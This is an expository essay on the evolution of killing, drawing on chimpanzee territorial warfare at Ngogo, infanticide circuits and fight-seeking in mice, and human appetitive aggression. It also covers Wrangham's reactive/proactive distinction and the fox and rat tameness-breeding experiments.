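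Natural selection favors winning land only if it leads to more descendants. Brian Wood, Mitani and two others tested this in *Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression* by comparing the three years before the expansion with the three years after it. They started the second period eight months after the chimpanzees began using the new land, to allow for pregnancy. Births rose from 15 to 37. More females, or more females of prime breeding age, could have caused this rise, so the team also estimated each female's chance of giving birth in a given year. It was about 2.3 times as high after the expansion (95% credible interval 1.3 to 4.0).

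Infants also became less likely to die before the age of three, with the probability falling from 41% to 8%. The team estimated that the risk of death had been 5.7 times as high before the expansion, but the confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 21.5, so the size of the improvement is very uncertain. Combining births and survival, the team calculated that a female who lived to 50 would have 2.2 young reach the age of three under the earlier conditions and 7.4 under the later ones.

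Wood and his colleagues considered several other explanations for the rise in births. Infant deaths at Ngogo fell while births rose, so the increase didn't come from more females losing infants and becoming fertile again sooner. The later period didn't have more breeding females without young infants either. Better fruit seasons were a more serious possibility, because fruit had been increasing over the long term, but the proportion of trees in fruit each month was no higher in the three years after the expansion than in the three before. Arizona State University's *Lethal aggression, territorial expansion in wild chimpanzees lead to more births* specifies that this comparison concerns the old part of the territory, where a change unrelated to the new land would appear.

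The team thinks females ate better and had less competition for food. Infants may also have been safer because there were fewer neighbours to kill them. Michael Wilson, who took no part in the study, told Live Science that neighbours are a major cause of infant deaths (*A decade-long chimp war ended in a baby boom for the victors*). The killings would have benefited the killers in either case, but the deaths alone could have made infants safer, without any new land.

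This evidence comes from one expansion by one community, and no comparison community went through the same years without expanding, so something else, such as an unnoticed change in disease, could have affected the results. The earlier period may also have been unusually bad. If females who lived to 50 had only 2.2 young reach the age of three, and some of those died before adulthood, the community would probably have been shrinking. Yet it had at least 144 members in the late 1990s and 154 in early 2010. Births and survival might therefore have partly recovered without the expansion. Mitani told Popular Science, for *Chimpanzees’ brutal battle for territory leads to a baby boom*, that the extent of the improvement still surprised him.

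The effect of the killings is also hard to separate from the effect of the community's size. Ngogo had so many males that it might have pushed its neighbours back without killing anyone. Researchers would need to find similar expansions without killings to see how much the deaths contributed. A typical community has only ten to twelve males, according to Wrangham, and may seldom be able to expand as Ngogo did.

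Wood told Live Science that the winners' gains probably came at the losers' expense, with no increase in the total number of chimpanzees. A trait can spread without benefiting the species, so this doesn't count against the hypothesis. But the figures cover only one decade, and an adaptation needs a benefit that recurred over many generations. They also measure the success of a whole community, so they don't show whether the males who killed did better than those who stayed home.

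### Why a male joins

In the toy model only the attackers share the benefit, but new land is open to everyone in the community. Ngogo males fathered all the infants born there, including the extra ones, and a male who never patrolled could father some of them. Biologists call such a male a free rider, because he benefits from an effort without contributing to it. If free riders leave more descendants than patrollers, the readiness to patrol should decline even though the whole community benefits from patrols.

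The model can be adapted to show when a male gains by joining an attack. Let V be the value of the land to each male, whether he joins or not, and let d be the amount by which his presence raises the chance of winning it. He gains by joining if dV is greater than his expected loss, C/n², where n is the size of the party including him. With V = 1, C = 6 and d = 0.02, he should stay at home if he would bring the party to 13, since his expected loss would be 0.036, but join if he would bring it to 20, since the loss would be 0.015. However, his presence probably makes less difference in a party of 20, so d would be smaller too. Lowering the expected loss to each attacker therefore reduces the free-rider problem but doesn't necessarily solve it.

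Kinship could help explain the killing if the males who benefit are close relatives, since they would share many genes. But the anthropologist David Watts explains in Arizona State University's *ASU-led study shows how working together on patrols benefits chimps* (2017) that the males at Ngogo are only slightly more related to each other than to the males they fight. Bonds between particular animals may matter more than average relatedness. Sylvain Lemoine and his co-authors propose in *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* that unrelated chimpanzees who have cooperated many times before are less tempted to leave each other to fight alone. They draw on *Group-level cooperation in chimpanzees is shaped by strong social ties*, which analysed encounters with neighbours between 1997 and 2018 and counted animals as participants only if they actively approached.

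Males who father more young have more to gain from extra land, so they should patrol more. Over 20 years at Ngogo, males with more offspring and higher rank did join more patrols, but some males with no offspring in the community also patrolled often.

The pattern is weaker at Gombe. *Correlates of individual participation in boundary patrols by male chimpanzees* (Massaro, Gilby and colleagues, 2022) covers 180 patrols by the Kasekela community between 1978 and 2007. On average, a male joined 74.5% of them. Males who had ever been alpha joined 75% and the others 70%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Neither rank nor mating rate clearly predicted who went. The males that observers saw most often and those that hunted most also patrolled most. One male was left out of the main analysis because an injury in youth had effectively castrated him. He still joined 78% of the patrols,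 though he could not have been doing it for offspring of his own. An inherited urge that once served reproduction fits his behaviour better than a calculation of his own prospects does.

Males at Ngogo joined only 33% of the patrols that took place while they were in the community and young enough to go. The 77% figure from the 1990s counted only males who were present when a patrol set off. But patrols at the two sites were similar in size, with about nine adult males at Ngogo and a median of eight at Gombe, where the community had only about eleven. Perhaps males join until a party is large enough to be safe, which would allow more of them to free-ride in a big community. The Gombe team also counted every male in the party at the start of a patrol as a participant, so they may have missed some reluctance, though these males stayed for nearly the whole patrol.

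Fear of punishment doesn't seem to explain why males go. Watts and his colleagues have seen no sign that chimpanzees punish those who stay behind. Wrangham and Glowacki found no reports of social rewards for those who attack.

Kevin Langergraber, who led the 20-year study at Ngogo, favours an explanation called group augmentation. A male stays in the same community all his life, which can last more than 50 years. If he helps it to grow while he is young, he will later have more companions to defend him and his offspring. This would explain why males patrol before they have offspring. But males who don't patrol also benefit from a larger community. Group augmentation gives each male a larger stake in the community's growth, but it explains his patrolling only if his own contribution makes enough difference to that growth. If the size of the Ngogo community helped to cause its later split,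 growth can also go too far.

Patrolling may be less burdensome, and more rewarding in itself, than the free-rider problem implies. It still has burdens. Watts and his colleagues found that males on patrol had cortisol and testosterone levels about 25% higher than normal, and males at Gombe spent less time feeding on patrols than on other trips to the edge of their range. But Massaro and colleagues point out that a patrol can find fruit or females in places that would be dangerous to visit alone, and 26% of the patrols took place on the same day as a hunt. Once a party is near the border, dropping out may be riskier than staying.

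Spotted hyenas that attack lions together seem to respond to risk in a similar way. *Determinants of hyena participation in risky collective action* found that low risk predicted joint attacks better than high benefits did. The hyenas attacked more readily when there were many of them and no male lions, while their need for food was a weaker predictor. Those that took part were also more likely to feed at the carcass afterwards. Chimpanzees seldom get such a direct benefit from a killing. The Ngogo chimpanzees gained their new land in 2009, eleven years after the first of the 21 deaths, so males probably need some immediate reward for going on patrol, such as company, the chance of meat or excitement.

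### Why killing pays bonobos less

Bonobos are as closely related to humans as chimpanzees are, but they rarely if ever kill each other. In 2004, Wrangham attributed this to diet. Chimpanzees depend on scattered fruit and often have to split up to find enough of it. Bonobos' diet lets them stay together in fairly stable parties, so neighbours seldom find one alone. Under the square law, eight attackers who catch a lone neighbour each run a risk of about 1 in 128, but the risk rises to more than 1 in 8 if the neighbour has three companions who fight back.

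Differences among chimpanzees fit the same explanation, at least loosely. Lemoine and his co-authors suggest that some populations kill less because more plentiful and predictable food lets them form larger parties of both sexes. At Taï, killings between communities have been rare even when the chimpanzees lived at higher density than they do now. At Fongoli in Senegal, where a community has a very large range and probably meets few neighbours, the males don't patrol and observers have recorded no killings of neighbours. *Sex-specific association patterns in bonobos and chimpanzees reflect species differences in cooperation* reports that males at Taï still associate mainly with other males, so a shortage of potential attackers can't be the reason killings are rare there, and a better candidate is that potential victims are safer.

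Bonobos may also have less to gain from killing. Their groups sometimes associate peacefully, which nobody has reported in chimpanzees. Wilson told Live Science that a male chimpanzee who sees a male from another group can benefit only by taking his territory or his life. Bonobos who can feed beside their neighbours would gain less from killing them, and might lose access to the neighbours' food. But it is hard to tell cause from effect, because bonobo groups may tolerate each other only because meetings have never been very dangerous.

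The ecological explanation leaves open whether bonobos lack the urge to kill or only the opportunity. Inherited behaviour can change quite quickly under different conditions. Wrangham gives the example of olive and hamadryas baboons, which separated about 300,000 years ago and still form different kinds of groups after many generations in captivity. Selection could also have removed the urge to kill in bonobos if killing rarely benefited them, and some researchers think selection made them less aggressive in general. Or bonobos might still have the urge but almost never meet the conditions that trigger it. The most informative case would be a lone bonobo meeting a large party of hostile males from another group, but bonobos' way of life makes such meetings rare.

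## What triggers an attack, and whether killing is wanted for itself

Because researchers can't directly observe an urge to attack, they imitate the conditions that might set it off and watch what the animal does. They have done this with wild chimpanzees and have gone much further with mice, whose brains they can also alter.

### A stranger's call

The pant-hoot is a loud chimpanzee call that carries over long distances. In an experiment published in 2001, Michael Wilson, Marc Hauser and Richard Wrangham played the pant-hoot of a single foreign male through a loudspeaker to parties of chimpanzees from the Kanyawara community. Parties with three or more adult males consistently answered with a chorus of loud calls and approached the speaker together. Parties with fewer males usually stayed silent, approached less often, and moved more slowly when they did. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees*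 gives a stricter version of the result, in which only parties with at least three adult males approached.

Males of high and low rank responded alike, although high-ranking males might be expected to gain more from driving rivals away. The response was also similar wherever in the territory the call came from, whereas a male who attacked only to protect valuable land would presumably care more about an intruder in the middle of it than at the edge. The number of companions seems to have mattered more than what was at stake, which fits a simple inherited rule about relative strength better than a calculation of the benefits.

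Researchers at Taï played chimpanzees the calls of familiar neighbours, strangers and members of their own group. When the calls simulated an intruder, parties with at least three adult males called back and smaller parties kept quiet. This is the same threshold as in a population that kills more often, although chimpanzees at Taï rarely kill. The chimpanzees could tell the callers apart and were more cautious with strangers than with familiar neighbours, so unfamiliarity alone doesn't make an attack more likely. In real encounters at both Taï and Ngogo, patrols that moved towards intruders also tended to be larger, with more adult males, than patrols that retreated.

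These experiments test only the first step of an attack. No real intruder was present for the chimpanzees to attack, and a party that answers with a loud chorus may only want to drive the intruder away, since a silent approach would be more likely to catch him. It is also unclear whether males in small parties hold back because they feel no urge to attack or because they are too afraid to act on it. Mouse brains seem to control the urge and the action separately. Minakuchi, Guthman and colleagues (2022), in *Independent inhibitory control mechanisms for aggressive motivation and action*, found that different inhibitory mechanisms restrain each.

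### Male mice that stop killing pups

Male house mice often kill newborn pups, and mating stops this behaviour for a few weeks. In *Genetic Mediation of Infanticide and Parental Behavior*, Perrigo, Belvin and colleagues (1993) tested each male by placing a pup one to three days old at the far end of his cage. An infanticidal male typically walks up to the pup, lunges and kills it with rapid bites to the head and back. Most of the other males groom the pup, carry it to their nest and keep it warm, and a few ignore it.

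About half of the virgin males in a laboratory mouse stock called CF-1 kill pups. Immediately after mating, the proportion rises to 90%. About three weeks after mating, when any resulting young would have been born, almost none of the males kill, and most behave like parents. Many start killing again 50 to 60 days after mating, by which time those young would have been weaned.

The males don't seem to recognise their own offspring. Perrigo and his co-authors cite earlier experiments in which a pup's relatedness to the male had no detectable effect on how he treated it. The timing protects his young instead, because a pup already alive when he mates can't come from that mating, but one he meets three weeks later could. During the safe period he will also look after pups that another male fathered.

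The male must somehow track the time since mating. In *Time and Sex in the Male Mouse*, Perrigo, Belvin and Vom Saal (1992) kept males on artificial days of either 22 or 27 hours, half light and half dark. The change from killing to care depended on how many of these days had passed, not how many hours. For example, a male who changed after 18 artificial days would do so after 16.5 ordinary days on the short schedule and just over 20 on the long one.

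Perrigo, Belvin and Vom Saal (1991), in *Individual variation in the neural timing of infanticide and parental behavior*, found that males can change from killing young to caring for them after mating even without a cycle of light and dark. Constant darkness slowed the change, but it still came within three weeks of mating. Each male also had his own typical delay, which was similar when he mated at six and nine months old but much longer at 18 months. Most males alternate between killing and caring for several days before they settle into caring.

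Selection appears able to change the urge to kill without changing its timing. In a stock descended from wild mice trapped in Alberta, 80 to 90% of virgin males kill pups, far more than in CF-1. But when Perrigo and colleagues compared 20 males from this stock with 28 CF-1 males, killing declined after mating on much the same schedule in both stocks. When they crossed the two stocks, the sons mostly resembled their mother's stock in how often they killed, which points to an inherited difference. Upbringing also mattered, since wild-stock males killed even more often when CF-1 foster mothers raised them.

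Researchers disagree about whether mating alone is enough to stop the killing. In CF-1 mice it is enough, even if the male never sees the female again. But *Killing behaviors in rodents* (d'Isa, Bebas and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on house mice in which mating had little effect unless the male then lived with the pregnant female. In Harvard Gazette's *parental controls* (2014), the Harvard neuroscientist Catherine Dulac reported that half of the males that researchers separated from females immediately after mating still became paternal three weeks later. Differences between strains probably explain much of this disagreement.

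The change from attacking pups to tolerating them can also become permanent. Among Mongolian gerbils, over 60% of inexperienced males tried to eat pups when their mate wasn't pregnant, but none harmed a pup in the last week of her pregnancy. When the experimenter took the pregnant female away for one to three days, half of the inexperienced males started attacking pups again. Males that had already raised a litter never harmed a pup, even after three days without her.

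### The circuits behind the switch

Smell triggers the attack in mice. Researchers in Dulac's laboratory removed the vomeronasal organ, a pheromone detector in the nose, from virgin males. According to Harvard Magazine's *Locating the ‘Command Neurons That Drive Parental Behavior’* (2015), the males then built nests, put the pups in them and groomed them. Virgin males must therefore already have the circuits for parental care, which pup odours normally keep them from using. *Flipping the parental switch* describes the brain as having opposed circuits for killing and caring that compete to control the male's behaviour.

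One group of cells in the mouse hypothalamus seems to be specific to attacks on the young. Autry, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Urocortin-3 neurons in the mouse perifornical area promote infant-directed neglect and aggression*, found a marker of recent activity in these cells after virgin males had attacked pups, but not after males had fought each other or caught prey. They then made the cells sensitive to light in eight males and silenced the cells with a laser. Fewer of these males attacked pups, and the effect lasted until at least the next day. They were just as aggressive towards adult males as before.

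But silencing the cells did not make the males care for pups. Activating them in virgin females reduced maternal care without clearly increasing attacks, although three of 15 females rattled their tails at pups, a sign of aggression. So the cells contribute to pup killing but can't fully explain it, at least in females.

In male mice, mating and then living with the pregnant female alters another part of the circuit. The medial preoptic area, also in the hypothalamus, promotes parental care, and in virgin males it receives strong inhibitory signals from the medial amygdala. Ito, Sato and colleagues (2025), in *Synaptic plasticity in the medial preoptic area of male mice*, recorded from cells in its central part. Inhibition predominated in 10 of 12 cells (83%) from virgins, but in only 3 of 14 (21%) from males that had mated and then lived with the pregnant female. In this strain, neither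 mating nor living with a pregnant female was enough on its own to weaken the inhibition.

Changing a single gene's activity can have a similar effect. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Paternal behavior is controlled by preoptic Trpc5 neurons*, studied an ion channel that makes cells in the medial preoptic area easier to activate. Fathers have more of it there than hostile virgin males do. When the team raised its level in virgin males, the virgins retrieved pups and cared for them. But they also became less aggressive towards adult males, so this mechanism is less specific than the one Autry and her co-authors found.

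Males keep the circuit for killing pups after they become fathers. *A holistic review of fatherhood in humans and non-human animals* reports that stimulating the brain cells that connect the amygdalohippocampal area to the medial preoptic area makes fathers more likely to attack pups. A male that is gentle with every pup can therefore still have a working mechanism for killing them, and someone who tested him only in the third week after mating would have no reason to suspect it.

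Males could benefit from killing pups because a mother who loses her litter becomes fertile again sooner. In laboratory tests, though, a male attacks even with no female in his cage, when killing can't get him a mate. This is what we would expect if the pup's smell triggers an urge to attack and he is not pursuing the benefit. In some tests, a wire-mesh tube protects the pup, and many infanticidal males bite the mesh repeatedly. This also looks like a triggered attack, though an animal that wanted the pup dead might try to bite through the mesh too.

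### Mice that work for a fight

Some male mice seek out fights with weaker males even when unprovoked. Neuroscientists gave each of 76 male mice a panel with two holes. Poking his nose into one hole brought him a submissive male for five to ten seconds, and poking the other brought nothing. About 57% of the mice learned to prefer the first hole, and on the last day of training they attacked in 97% of their trials. The others showed no preference, though they readily learned a similar task to get water.

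The successful mice wanted more than company, since they poked less often when a perforated barrier kept them from attacking the other male. They also poked less often when the reward was a male who had never been defeated and might fight back, and returned to their old rate when the submissive male was brought back. A mouse trying to get rid of serious rivals should have shown more interest in the stronger opponent. Stimulating part of the hypothalamus already known to drive attacks made the mice poke sooner, and silencing it made them poke less.

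For a minority of male mice, attacking is rewarding enough to resemble an addiction. Golden, Heins and colleagues (2017), in *Compulsive Addiction-like Aggressive Behavior in Mice*, trained older males to press a lever for the chance to attack younger ones. In tests adapted from research on drug addiction, about 19% were what the team called "addicted". These mice were less likely to choose a different reward over a fight, would press the lever more times for each fight, were less deterred by punishment and relapsed more readily after a period without fights.

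Even this 19% had not shown a desire to kill. The other male normally survived and left the cage, and the mouse pressed the lever again. If the reward had been the other male's death, the mouse should eventually have lost interest, as the mice did when the first team stopped providing males to attack. So the reward must have been the attack itself, or perhaps the experience of winning. These experiments can't rule out that a death would have been even more rewarding, because they didn't offer one.

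*Attack Repertoires in Outbred Male CD1-Mice Are Associated with Nucleus Accumbens Neuroligin-2* (Goodwin, Anumolu and colleagues, 2026) compared 35 male mice that pressed a lever to get an opponent with 31 whose opponents arrived at about the same rate without a lever press. The two groups attacked on a similar proportion of trials, for about as long, and bit the same parts of the body, so watching the attacks would not have revealed which mice wanted them. Only a detailed computer analysis of their movements found differences in how they attacked. Activity across their brains also differed. Researchers studying wild chimpanzees usually have only a description of the attack, which is the least informative of these measures.

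Other rodents kill more than they can use. d'Isa and colleagues describe grasshopper mice that were offered 40 crickets one after another and killed them all but ate only the first six or seven, so hunger can't explain the later killings. The same team filmed wild yellow-necked mice attacking bank voles until the voles were dead or appeared to be, then ignoring the bodies. They conclude that the only apparent aim was to eliminate a competitor. That may be the evolutionary function of the attacks, but a mouse with an urge to attack anything that still moves would behave in the same way.

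### What a raider might enjoy

Wrangham proposed in 1999 that selection had favoured several feelings and abilities that make raiding attractive to chimpanzees and humans. These include a thrill at victory, enjoyment of the chase, a readiness to treat members of other groups as prey, ease in forming coalitions, and skill in judging who is stronger.

A raider could have every item on this list without wanting anyone dead. He can enjoy a chase even if the victim escapes, and he can win a fight by leaving his opponent helpless. Treating outsiders as prey comes closest to a wish to kill, and there is some evidence that chimpanzees do this. Goodall noticed that males at Gombe twisted their victims' limbs and tore their skin, as chimpanzees do with large prey but not usually in fights within the community. The link between patrolling and hunting is further evidence. But a predator normally wants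 meat, and males who kill an adult neighbour seldom eat him.

Some attacks end while the victim is still alive, which also counts against the idea that attackers want to kill. Basie could still walk after the attack at Ngogo. Goodall's team saw several Gombe males limp or crawl away from attacks, and these males were never seen alive again. If the attackers had wanted their victims dead, we would expect them to have stayed to finish killing them or come back to check. But chimpanzees may not understand how badly they have injured a victim, and a male who has stopped resisting may seem dead or dying to them.

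Raiders may get some of the pleasure from each other's company. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* reviews evidence that oxytocin, a hormone involved in social bonding, helps chimpanzees act together against other groups. Nobody has done the equivalent of the lever experiment with wild chimpanzees, so the items on Wrangham's list are still reasonable guesses.

### Humans who enjoy violence

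Unlike chimpanzees, people can describe what they felt. The psychologists Thomas Elbert, Roland Weierstall and several colleagues interviewed former fighters from conflicts in countries including Uganda, Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo. They use the term appetitive aggression for violence that people commit because they enjoy it. Their questionnaire has 15 questions, such as whether defeating an opponent is more fun when he bleeds. Many former fighters reported some enjoyment of violence. Elbert and his co-authors suggested in 2010 that this enjoyment developed from the pleasure of hunting.

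Weierstall, Elbert and others also surveyed prisoners in Rwanda accused or convicted of taking part in the 1994 genocide. Those who reported more enjoyment of violence tended to have fewer symptoms of post-traumatic stress than others with similar experiences. The researchers proposed that enjoyment protects perpetrators from trauma. The causation could also run the other way, because people who are hard to upset may find violence easier to enjoy.

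These interviews are good evidence that humans can find violence rewarding, but we can infer little from them about how common this is in other circumstances. Armed groups often reward cruelty and punish reluctance, and some of the Ugandan fighters had been abducted as children. Some former fighters describe their first killings as distressing and later ones as exciting. So people may partly learn to enjoy killing through repetition, even if the capacity to learn this evolved.

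Appetitive aggression is still the closest of these cases to wanting harm for its own sake. Someone who enjoys an opponent's pain cares about what happens to the opponent, not only about fighting. But pain and death are different outcomes, and a torturer may want his victim to stay alive.

### Reluctance to kill

The best-known evidence that people avoid killing is unreliable. In *Men Against Fire* (1947), the US Army historian S. L. A. Marshall claimed that only about 15 to 25% of American infantrymen in the Second World War fired their weapons in a typical engagement, partly because of an inner resistance to killing. Dave Grossman, a former army officer who taught psychology, popularized the idea in *On Killing* (1995) and argued that more realistic training had raised the firing rate to over 90% by the Vietnam War.

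Marshall said his figure came from interviews with hundreds of infantry companies. In 1988 the historian Roger Spiller reported that Marshall's surviving notebooks contained no sign of the statistics he would have needed. An officer who accompanied him to many of the interviews couldn't remember him asking who had fired. The historian Robert Engen later studied questionnaires that Canadian infantry officers completed during the same war, and found little evidence that soldiers refused to shoot. Marshall may have formed a real impression from talking to soldiers, but his percentages should not count as evidence.

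Even an accurate firing rate would be poor evidence of whether soldiers are reluctant to kill. Soldiers who are willing to kill may still hold their fire because they can't see a target, want to save ammunition, or fear being killed if they leave cover or reveal their position. A high rate wouldn't rule out reluctance either, because soldiers who fire may aim to miss or hope that someone else's bullet does the killing.

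Better evidence comes from a 2012 laboratory study by the psychologist Fiery Cushman and three colleagues. They asked volunteers to pretend to harm someone, for example by firing a fake gun at an experimenter or hitting a realistic baby doll against a table. Although the volunteers knew that nobody would be hurt, their blood vessels narrowed, a sign of stress, more than when they watched someone else do the same things or made similar nonviolent movements. People seem to be averse partly to the act itself, whatever its consequences. Similarly, the mice found attacking rewarding even though their opponents lived.

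Killing also seems to harm many of the people who do it. Shira Maguen and colleagues (2010) studied 2,797 American soldiers who had returned from Iraq, 40% of whom said they had killed someone or been responsible for a death. Those soldiers had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress, more alcohol abuse and more anger than the others, even after the researchers allowed for how much combat each had seen. The contrast with the Rwandan prisoners may reflect differences in who took part, what they did and how their companions treated it. Distress afterwards does not mean that a person was unwilling to kill.

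Neither set of findings fully explains human motives. People can have both an aversion to violent acts that weakens with practice and a capacity to enjoy violence under some conditions. A group that wants its members to kill would benefit from reducing the aversion and encouraging the enjoyment. A soldier who feels no pleasure may still kill because he has orders, or because he thinks the enemy will otherwise kill his friends.

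### Telling the motives apart

A rival's death from illness would help to distinguish the three readings of "lethal drive". The death would not satisfy an attacker with a conditional motive, though an attack that the rival survives may. It should satisfy an attacker who wants the rival dead for its own sake, and also one who kills as a means to something else, if the death brings about that other thing. To tell the last two motives apart, researchers would have to see whether the attacker loses interest in killing once it no longer gets him anything else.

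| Case | Best-fitting reading | Evidence that would favour another reading |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees approaching a lone male's call | Conditional motive | Males in small parties fetch allies and return to kill him (a terminal goal or a means) |
| Male mice killing pups | Conditional motive | Males stop once they learn that killing doesn't lead to mating (a means) |
| Mice pressing a lever to attack | Conditional motive, with the attack as the reward | Mice work as hard for a rival's death out of their sight (a terminal goal) |
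| Fighters who enjoy hurting people | Close to a terminal goal, though the goal is harm and not necessarily death | They enjoy staged fights just as much (a conditional motive) |
| Soldiers who kill reluctantly under orders | A means | They go on killing after the enemy surrenders and the orders change (either of the other readings) |

The evidence for Premise 2 of the argument from evolution is therefore strongest for conditional motives. The pup-killing mice are a better example of these than the chimpanzees, because researchers have found the cue that triggers the killing, its timing and parts of the neural circuit involved. However, the mice's behavior is less like coalitionary killing, since each male acts alone against a victim that can't fight back. Neither species provides good evidence that selection has produced a standing wish for others to die.

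The chimpanzee case is the hardest to settle because an experiment that risked a real killing would be unethical, but field researchers could still learn from unusual encounters. If a large patrol found a neighbour who was already dying of disease and attacked him anyway, that would suggest that the males wanted to attack and didn't just want him gone. If they looked him over and left, that would be harder to interpret, because a helpless animal might not trigger the urge to attack.

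## Reactive and proactive aggression

Silencing one group of brain cells in male mice reduced their attacks on pups but left them just as ready to fight each other. So one kind of aggression can change without the other changing. Richard Wrangham has built a theory of human evolution on a similar division. In *Two types of aggression in human evolution* (2018), he argues that reactive and proactive aggression differ in their appearance, triggers, development, nerve pathways and function.

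A reactive attacker, such as a man who punches someone for shoving him in a queue, is angry and will probably calm down once the other man backs off. A proactive attacker, such as a robber waiting in an alley, may feel very little. Abraham, in *The evolution of human aggression*, reports Wrangham's view that reactive aggression mostly defends resources or status against a competitor, while proactive aggression gets the attacker something, such as an infant's death or a resource someone else is guarding.

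An angry animal may attack a stronger one. But Wrangham says in the Harvard Gazette's *How violence pointed to virtue* that animals and people don't usually start a proactive attack that looks dangerous to the attacker. His rule of thumb for chimpanzees is five against one, because four can each hold a limb while the fifth injures the victim.

The first evidence for separate pathways came from cats. Researchers electrically stimulated points in cats' brains and produced two different attacks, which the National Academies call quiet biting attack, used on prey, and affective defence, the response of a frightened cat. Stimulating the medial hypothalamus produces the defensive attack, stimulating the central nucleus of the amygdala produces the predatory one, and stimulating a midbrain region called the periaqueductal grey can produce either. Wrangham told Abraham that rats and mice also use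 the same brain regions for both types but different pathways within them, and that in cats each type of attack inhibits the other.

A cat's quiet attack is on prey, though, so it is evidence about proactive aggression within a species only if the two share a mechanism. Rats are a closer comparison. A laboratory in Budapest studies rats that sometimes attack other rats by surprise and target vulnerable parts of the body, whereas rats that fight over food or females do neither.

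Wrangham places humans and their two closest relatives as follows.

| Species | Reactive aggression | Proactive aggression |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | Low | High |
| Chimpanzees | High | High |
| Bonobos | Lower than in chimpanzees | Low, perhaps absent |

### Peaceful or violent by nature

Philosophers and biologists have long disagreed about whether humans are naturally violent. Wrangham names Thomas Hobbes and Thomas Henry Huxley among those who thought so, and Jean-Jacques Rousseau and the Russian naturalist Peter Kropotkin among those who did not. He thinks each side noticed one type of aggression. As Rousseau's side would expect, people seldom lose their tempers and hit each other, but they are very good at planned violence.

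The first half of this claim has strong support. Wrangham (2019), in *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression*, reports that aggressive conflict is 100 to 1,000 times less frequent within human groups than among wild chimpanzees and bonobos. The original comparison with chimpanzees was preliminary and covered only one population of recently settled hunter-gatherers. The exact factor is therefore unreliable, but only an enormous error could account for the whole difference.

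Humans' high proactive aggression is harder to interpret, because it could reflect either an evolved attraction to killing or only the use of general intelligence to get rid of people who are in the way. Humans plan most things better than other animals do, so someone who plans a killing to get land may need only the desire for land and the ability to plan, with no special motive to kill. Wrangham's scheme describes how people attack and doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

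### Breeding foxes and rats for tameness

If selection can change one type of aggression without the other, humans could have become calmer while remaining dangerous. Wrangham infers from the separate wiring that it can, and says that breeders can produce rats with more proactive and less reactive aggression. Separate wiring isn't enough to prove this, because one gene can affect two circuits. When breeders select on a trait x, the expected change in another trait y in each generation is

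Δy = i · h_x · h_y · r · σ_y

Here i is the strength of selection, h_x and h_y are the square roots of the two traits' heritabilities, σ_y is the spread of y in the population, and r is the genetic correlation between the traits. If r is 0, y does not change. If r is 0.8 and the traits are equally heritable, y changes 80% as much as x, with each measured relative to its own spread. The psychologist Mara Brendgen and her colleagues found in 2006 that largely the same genetic influences lay behind reactive and proactive aggression in teachers' ratings of six-year-old twins. This counts against complete independence, although proactive aggression at that age, such as pushing a classmate to get a toy, is very different from an ambush.

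The best-known selection experiment began in 1959 in Novosibirsk, where the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev set out to breed tame foxes. He and Lyudmila Trut started with 30 male and 100 female silver foxes (a dark form of the red fox), most of them from a fur farm. An experimenter regularly offered each pup food by hand while trying to stroke it. The team bred only from the tamest animals, about one male in twenty and one female in five, and didn't train any of the foxes.

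By the sixth generation some pups whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters as dogs do. Such pups made up 18% of the tenth generation, 35% of the twentieth, and at least 70% after about 40 years and more than 30 generations. Some of the foxes also had floppy ears, curled tails or white patches. Around 1970 the institute started a second line, bred from the most aggressive foxes, and the foxes in this line attacked people who approached their cages.

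Starting in the early 1970s, the institute did the same with wild-caught brown rats. After more than 60 generations, the tame rats let a gloved hand pick them up and the aggressive rats attacked it. Swapping pups between mothers did not remove the difference, so the rats didn't learn it from the mothers that raised them. The tame rats also had smaller adrenal glands and lower levels of a stress hormone.

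These experiments show that selection can substantially reduce reactive aggression within decades. They are weaker evidence that it can do so without affecting proactive aggression, because the breeders chose animals by their response to people, which depends largely on fear and defence. Pet cats accept handling but still stalk birds, which is a hint that the two can change independently. A better test would be to breed rats for calmness when another rat provokes them, then measure how often they attack other rats by surprise.

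Critics have mostly disputed the claims about the foxes' ears and coats. Domesticated mammals often share traits such as short faces, small teeth and white patches, which biologists call the domestication syndrome. The foxes seemed to show that selection for tameness alone produces it. Kathryn Lord and three colleagues disputed this in 2020 in *The history of farm foxes undermines the animal domestication syndrome*. The Russian foxes descended from animals that fur farmers in eastern Canada had bred since the late 19th century, and some Canadian foxes were tame and spotted decades before Belyaev began. His foxes may therefore have inherited these traits from the farms, and the traits could have become more common by chance in a small breeding population.

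Evidence from rats partly supports the critics. When Frank Albert and colleagues crossed the tame and aggressive lines, they found a region of the genome that affected white spots but had no significant effect on tameness. Wrangham accepts that the traits don't always occur together and claims only that they do so more often than by chance. The dispute hardly affects the finding that breeders can select for tameness, but it matters a great deal for claims about human evolution, because Wrangham has to infer temperament from the faces and teeth of fossils.

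### How executions might have made humans gentler

In primate groups with several adults of each sex, an alpha male usually wins his rank by beating the other males one at a time, and he tends to father the most young. Explaining why human males became less aggressive therefore requires explaining what stopped such males from leaving the most descendants. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm proposed that other males killed them, an idea he called the execution hypothesis.

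Boehm based his account on recent hunter-gatherers. Among them, no man dominates by force, because the other men act together to stop anyone who tries, and they kill him if milder measures fail. Boehm called this a reverse dominance hierarchy. He proposed that it began in the middle Pleistocene, several hundred thousand years ago, when bullied males began to gang up on violent alphas. Men who couldn't control their tempers then left fewer descendants, so people gradually became tamer.

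An alliance that could kill the strongest man in the group could kill anyone else. People became vulnerable if they had a reputation for selfishness, making trouble or even bringing bad luck. Those who shared food and followed the group's rules were safer. Wrangham compares their good behaviour to a tax they pay to avoid something worse. Boehm thought this pressure eventually produced moral emotions, such as shame and a sense of fairness.

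The executions needn't have been common. Suppose, using invented figures, that in every generation a group kills the most reactively aggressive 1% of its men before they have children, that such aggression follows a bell curve, and that its heritability is 0.3. Removing the top 1% lowers the men's average by 0.027 standard deviations. Heritability reduces the effect on the next generation to 0.008, and this is halved because the group kills only men. At that rate, the average would fall by one standard deviation in about 250 generations, or a little over 6,000 years. Wrangham thinks the pressure lasted for at least 12,000 generations. But by the same arithmetic, any other weak pressure against aggression could also have worked in the time available, so the calculation doesn't favour executions over the alternatives.

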